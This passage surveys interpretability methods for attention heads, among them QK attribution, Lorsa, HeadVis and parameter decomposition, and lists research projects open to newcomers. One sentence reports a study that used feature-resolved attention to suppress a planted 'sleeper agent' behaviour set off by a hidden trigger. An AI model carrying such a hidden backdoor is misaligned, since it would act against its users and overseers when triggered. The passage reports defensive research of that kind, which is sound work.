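Their first attempt, QK diagonalization, passes a head's query and key vectors through separate encoders. The first query feature interacts only with the first key feature, the second with the second, and so on. In the rank-1 version, each feature has a single activation on each side, and the attention score is the sum of their products:

score(i, j) ≈ Σ_f q_f(i) · k_f(j)

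Training compares the attention pattern that these scores produce with the real one.

The rank-1 version could not reproduce the real patterns well with a reasonably low L0. In almost every variant, only about a thousand features contributed much, and these were induction features. Many of them were interpretable, including one for induction on surnames and another for words about spatial directions. When the team trained on several heads at once, half of the extra features raised attention scores and half lowered them, so they cancelled out. Adding more features did not help.

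The researchers suspected that rank-1 features were the problem and moved to higher ranks. Lorsa's results are consistent with this, since its error rose sharply when He and colleagues made the QK circuits smaller than those of the original heads. The way induction works suggests a reason. In Anthropic's July 2025 update, Olah describes the matching in an induction head's QK circuit as a rule that applies to any feature. A rank-1 feature can compare only one query direction with one key direction, so such a general rule needs many rank-1 features.

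#### QK attribution

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, took a different approach at Anthropic that July. They did not train a new model of the QK circuit, but used SAE features from the residual stream to break down each head's actual attention scores. Before the softmax, and leaving aside scaling and positional effects, the score between query position q and key position k is

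score(q, k) = x(q)ᵀ · W_QK · x(k)

Replacing each x with its SAE reconstruction (activations aᵢ times directions dᵢ, plus a constant) and the SAE's error gives

score(q, k) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ(q) · aⱼ(k) · [dᵢᵀ · W_QK · dⱼ] + terms with constants and errors

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one query feature paired with one key feature. Diagonalization pairs each query feature with only one key feature, while this method allows every pairing. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 pairs to rank.

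To find which heads mattered for a given step, the researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to every link between features in adjacent layers. They worked one layer at a time to avoid tracing paths through several attention layers, because the number of such paths grows exponentially with the distance between features.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. "Concordance heads" carried information from "banana" when the stated color was right, and "discordance heads" did so when it was wrong. Pairing a yellow query feature with a banana key feature raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while a red query feature had the opposite effect. When the researchers weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one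 in these heads' query inputs, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model worked out the banana's color and compared it with the stated one, as they had expected it to.

The same heads also distinguished correct from incorrect sums, such as 18+5=23 and 18+6=23. They could be doing several jobs or one general job of checking whether two things fit together.

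Another prompt showed how widely the model distributes a simple task. It mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with "Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". To prevent this, the researchers had to alter the key inputs of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when those patterns are free to change, later heads compensate for the ones that stop attending.

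QK attribution explains the score for one position. Because softmax makes positions compete for attention, a full explanation may also have to cover why a head did not attend elsewhere, and researchers still had to look for such effects by hand. The method also analyses one original head at a time and does not recover features that span heads.

In *Feature-Resolved Attention*, Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues also divide attention into contributions from individual features. They used this method in a small language model to completely suppress a planted "sleeper agent" behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off.

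The Lorsa team has since combined the two lines of work. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that traces circuits in the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B, using Lorsa for attention and transcoders for MLP layers. For each Lorsa head in a circuit, the tool lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention. This helps explain attention scores for units that can span several original heads. However, the scores come from Lorsa's own QK circuits, so they explain the original model only to the extent that Lorsa has learned the same computation.

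## Studies of 2026 and projects open to newcomers

Attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all learn new units from a layer's activations. Two studies published in the same week of May 2026 took different approaches. Luger and colleagues at Anthropic examined individual heads, partly to learn what a good decomposition would have to reproduce. The interpretability company Goodfire decomposed the weights directly.

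### Individual heads in HeadVis

HeadVis is a browser tool for studying one head at a time. It shows the head's attention patterns on many pieces of text, metrics such as an induction score, and plots of the head's query, key and output vectors. It can also run QK attribution on any pair of tokens.

Earlier work had found an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps compute line width, the number of characters since the last line break. On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found that this head has three unrelated jobs. It attends from one newline to the previous one. When the tokenizer splits a long word, the head attends from the later piece to the earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret". The tokenizer also splits years such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the last three digits to the leading 1. The head's query, key and output vectors formed a separate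 cluster for each job.

The team is fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, but does not know whether other heads also perform its tasks. When the researchers tested its year task by varying the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attention patterns and feature attributions had not revealed this cut-off.

The results were different for a mid-layer head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, and its vectors formed one continuous cloud. Its OV circuit always copies content from the attended token, much as an induction head does. Its QK circuit connects a position where the model is about to produce some content with a position that the model has marked as holding that content, which might be the correct option in a question or the right label in a sentiment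 task.

These cases involve different features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. In the line-width head's year job, by contrast, the features that the weights group together are all about years. The team's best guess is that the answer-selection head does one high-rank job, but they are not fully convinced because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

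Attention patterns can also hide what a head responds to. One head attends from a country to a city that does not belong to it. The team tested it on 185 sentences that listed five cities as being in one country. When one city was foreign, it received more attention than any of the other four 98% of the time. The pattern was much less clear on real text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the seemingly unrelated word "a", where an earlier head had written Zambia-related features. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This behaviour needs two heads, but they work in sequence, so it is not an example of superposition within a layer.

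### Confidence without a confirmed example

Luger and colleagues suspect that some attentional features span several heads, but write that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". This looks like a retreat from April 2025, when Jermyn and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, reported "significant evidence of attention superposition" and said they had become more confident in it.

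The two statements are compatible because they concern different kinds of evidence. The 2025 evidence was an aggregate result: transcoders whose features could combine heads performed better. That is a reason to expect shared features, but it does not identify one and show how it works. Luger and colleagues want one behaviour that is hard to interpret from any single head and becomes clear when several are viewed together. They exclude even a known group of heads that cooperate on line breaks, because each head makes sense alone. The induction features of 2025 would probably fail for the same reason, since they relied mainly on recognisable induction heads.

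Luger and colleagues also criticise existing decomposition methods for giving every unit a rank-1 OV circuit, which splits a single job such as copying into many features. If the answer-selection head does one job, these methods would split that job too.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained a small language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They then rewrote each of its 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embeddings, as a sum of rank-1 subcomponents:

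W ≈ Σ_c u_c · v_cᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. A layer's query matrix outputs the six heads' query vectors joined end to end, so u_c has a slice for every head, and a single subcomponent can change the queries of all six.

A matrix can be split into subcomponents in endless ways, and training must select one. A second network estimates which subcomponents the model needs at each token position, and a penalty keeps the number of needed subcomponents small. The model's output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the other subcomponents is removed, fully or partly, and training searches for the combinations that change the output most. This discourages splits with a separate subcomponent for each example, because the unneeded ones would interfere whenever they were left in. The final decomposition had about 10,000 subcomponents, of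 which the model needed about 205 at an average position.

The split also divides up the attention scores. Leaving scaling aside, the score in head h is

score_h(i, j) = Σ_a Σ_b [v_a · x(i)] × [u_a(h) · R · u_b(h)] × [v_b · x(j)]

Here a runs over query subcomponents, b runs over key subcomponents, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so researchers can use it to see how strongly a given pair of subcomponents acts in each head.

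In layer 1 (counting from zero), one pair of query and key subcomponents produces attention to recent tokens. Its effect is strongest in head 1, which looks like an ordinary previous-token head, but it acts across most of the layer. When the team removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. The heads also seemed to differ in most of the information they read from those tokens, which Bushnaq and colleagues call weak evidence against simple redundancy.

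Another pair detects phrases such as "it is". Its query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and its key subcomponent responds to "it". The pair acts mainly in head 3 and slightly in head 5, with almost no effect elsewhere. The detector is crude and often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Subcomponents can span all heads by default, so small weights in several heads are weak evidence that a computation is spread across them. But this pair shows that the method can find a computation that sits mostly in one head, which makes the previous-token result more informative.

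The previous-token pair is still a difficult case for the method. In a forum discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a team member conceded that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer that are all in use at every position. Both halves of the pair are needed on more than 96% of tokens. If several heads had their own previous-token mechanisms that read the same directions, little in the method would favor separating them.

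The query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent to direct attention to punctuation and newlines, at different distances in different heads. Ablating the query subcomponent therefore affects more than previous-token attention. A more specific test removed only the original pair's contribution to the attention scores, and this also eliminated attention to recent tokens across the heads.

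Bushnaq and colleagues call these computations distributed. They reserve "attention head superposition" for a layer whose heads share more computations than there are heads, which they do not claim to have shown. The previous-token pair also does not meet the standard of Luger and colleagues, because head 1 is easy to interpret by itself.

Goodfire says in its *Paper Summary* that no earlier method could automatically identify attention computations that span heads. This claim is too strong, because multi-token transcoders learn a mix of heads for every feature. The advance is that the decomposition also explains how the weights produce the attention scores.

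It does so imperfectly. When the team kept only the subcomponents marked as needed, the small model predicted text about as well as it had after 8–12% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations still found some that drastically changed the output.

Researchers can also change the model instead of the method. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to use as few attention links between tokens as possible. The retrained models kept only 0.2–0.4% of the links and predicted text almost as well. On a copying task, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the retrained GPT-2's behaviour, compared with 61 in the original. However, the simpler circuit need not resemble the one it replaced.

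### Finding and reproducing a shared feature

Luger and colleagues advise anyone who studies attention to start by spending a few hours using HeadVis on an open model. In their experience, this is often enough to find a head that clearly illustrates the problem one wants to work on. They also made most of the current project proposals.

The most direct project is to find the missing example, a behaviour that makes sense only across several heads. A newcomer could start with two tokens that have a clear relationship, rank the heads in a layer by how much they attend between them, and look for a group whose individual patterns seem unrelated. The feature might also be hidden in the weak activations of many heads that each look interpretable from their strong activations. HeadVis is useful for checking weak activations because it samples text from each tenth of a head's activation range.

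A convincing example would show that no single head explains the behaviour and that removing the whole group eliminates it. To show superposition, the researcher would also have to count the other features those heads carry.

Once someone has found a real example of attention superposition, the next project Luger and colleagues propose is to build a toy model that reproduces it. Researchers would first measure how often the real features occur, separately and together, then train a small transformer on data with the same statistics. The transformer should have fewer heads than features and, unlike Anthropic's model with five features in two heads, should compute its own attention patterns. The project would succeed if the features spread across heads as they do in the real model without the designer forcing them to. Researchers could then change one condition at a time to find out what causes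 the spreading.

### Splitting and describing heads

Another proposal is to split a polysemantic head into heads with one job each. For the line-width head, this means finding weights for three heads that isolate the three jobs and together reproduce the original's output. Outsiders do not have Haiku's weights, so they would first need to find a similar head in an open model. Luger and colleagues found theirs without much searching and expect there are more.

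*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) suggests one way to begin. It breaks each head of Llama 3.2-1B into singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ordered by strength, and uses a language model to label the top three. In one head, some vectors concerned holiday words such as "pumpkin" and "Halloween", while others concerned position in the text. But the directions a head uses for different jobs need not be perpendicular, so one singular vector can mix several jobs.

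Softmax also makes this harder because each new head's attention weights must sum to one even where the head has nothing to do. The head therefore needs a harmless place to attend, such as a token from which its OV circuit moves almost nothing. The split should also hold on text not used to fit the weights. Luger and colleagues think the exercise is worthwhile even if it ignores superposition, and their larger goal is a procedure that works automatically on any head.

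They would also like a complete description of one high-rank head that is plausibly monosemantic. The answer-selection head is a candidate, though they say they are "nowhere near" describing it fully. The first step is to write a rule explicit enough for a person or a language model to predict where the head will attend in any text. The rule succeeds if its predictions hold across the whole range of text, including examples with weak attention. They speculate that many attentional features may need only two to six dimensions, a size researchers have interpreted before, while others may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

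A more modest project is to run existing decompositions on a few early-layer heads that are already easy to understand. Luger and colleagues consider this the easiest way to get a sense of how well the methods work. If a head has three clear jobs, a good method should produce separate features for each. If their criticism of rank-1 OV circuits is right, methods that use such circuits should produce many features for a copying head's one job. The project would succeed if it showed which of the known jobs each method recovers and how it fails on the others.

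Nobody has to train new dictionaries for this, because Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers attention-output SAEs on its *GEMMA-2-9B* page. Its *Gemma-3-12B-IT* page includes HeadVis alongside Google's Gemma Scope 2 release for the same model.

### Long contexts and competition for attention

Researchers have done less work on heads that often attend far back in a text. Luger and colleagues suggest adapting HeadVis to long contexts, for example to study how a system prompt guides an assistant through a conversation. A newcomer could start by ranking heads by how far back they attend, which the released code can measure. A good result would be to identify what a head retrieves from far back and correctly predict what happens when that material is moved or changed.

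They also ask how often heads use softmax competition to set priorities, such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". If a head gives A a score of 8, B a score of 4 and ten other tokens a score of 0, A receives about 98% of the attention and B about 2%. Without A, B's share rises to about 85%, although its score has not changed. Attribution of single scores cannot reveal this rule. A simple first test is to delete a head's preferred token from many texts and record where the attention goes. Repeating the test across a model's heads would show how common such priorities are, provided that the same order reappeared on new texts.

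The toy model by Greenspan and Wynroe relied on such priorities, with two heads using roughly opposite orders. A head that seems to have an odd second function might therefore be part of a shared computation, so this project is also useful for finding superposition.

### Problems left from January 2024

Several items on the list Anthropic published in January 2024 are still relevant. One is to find surprising uses of attention in real models. A newcomer can start by browsing heads for behaviour that their top tokens do not explain. A finding counts once it holds up in tests on controlled prompts, as the country-and-city result did. Another item is to explain a very simple attention circuit in full. A newcomer could choose one early head and trace its output to a later part of the model that uses it. Each part of the explanation should then predict the effect of an intervention.

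Anthropic also asked for a toy language model with superposition across layers. Such a model has become more interesting since Jermyn and colleagues found evidence in 2025 of attention representations that span layers. One could give a two-layer model more known features than either layer can hold alone, then check whether the trained weights split individual features between the layers. A related proposal is to build a toy model without superposition, compress it into a smaller model with superposition, and study the errors. Any method for undoing the compression could then be checked against the original weights.

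### Tools and computing needs

Anthropic hosts HeadVis for every head of Gemma 3 1B. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) extended it to 37 models and more than 36,000 heads on Neuronpedia, where users can search by metric and download the data. Newcomers can use both versions without a GPU.

Using HeadVis on another model takes some programming, because Luger and colleagues released a working interface but only a skeleton of the code that collects data from a model. They suggest having Claude Code fill it in, and give GPT-2 as an example. Splitting scores into feature pairs also requires a trained sparse dictionary. Anthropic does not maintain the repository.

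For Lorsa, the easiest starting point is the Lorsa team's public circuit-tracing tool. Goodfire has released its parameter-decomposition library and the decomposed 67-million-parameter model.

*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* is a small follow-up written at Goodfire for a hackathon. AI agents ran the experiments, which trained a single number, the strength of one value subcomponent in the last attention layer. Training on about four German tokens destroyed the model's ability to predict German. A standard fine-tuning method needed 32 tokens to do this with similarly little damage to English. The comparison favors the subcomponent, because the original decomposition had already used German text to find it.

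Most of these projects need little compute. Toy models, deletion tests and splitting one head can all be done with models no larger than GPT-2 Small, and the released dictionaries make it easy to compare existing methods. Training a new parameter decomposition is harder. The main run took 400,000 steps, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several settings usually need retuning for each model. Long contexts also require a lot of compute, since the number of possible attention links grows with the square of the length. A text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion possible links per head.

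People outside the large companies have already done work of this kind. Independent researchers did much of the 2024 SAE study of GPT-2 Small, with help from mentors. The parameter-decomposition paper had eight authors, of whom three were at the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme and one was independent.
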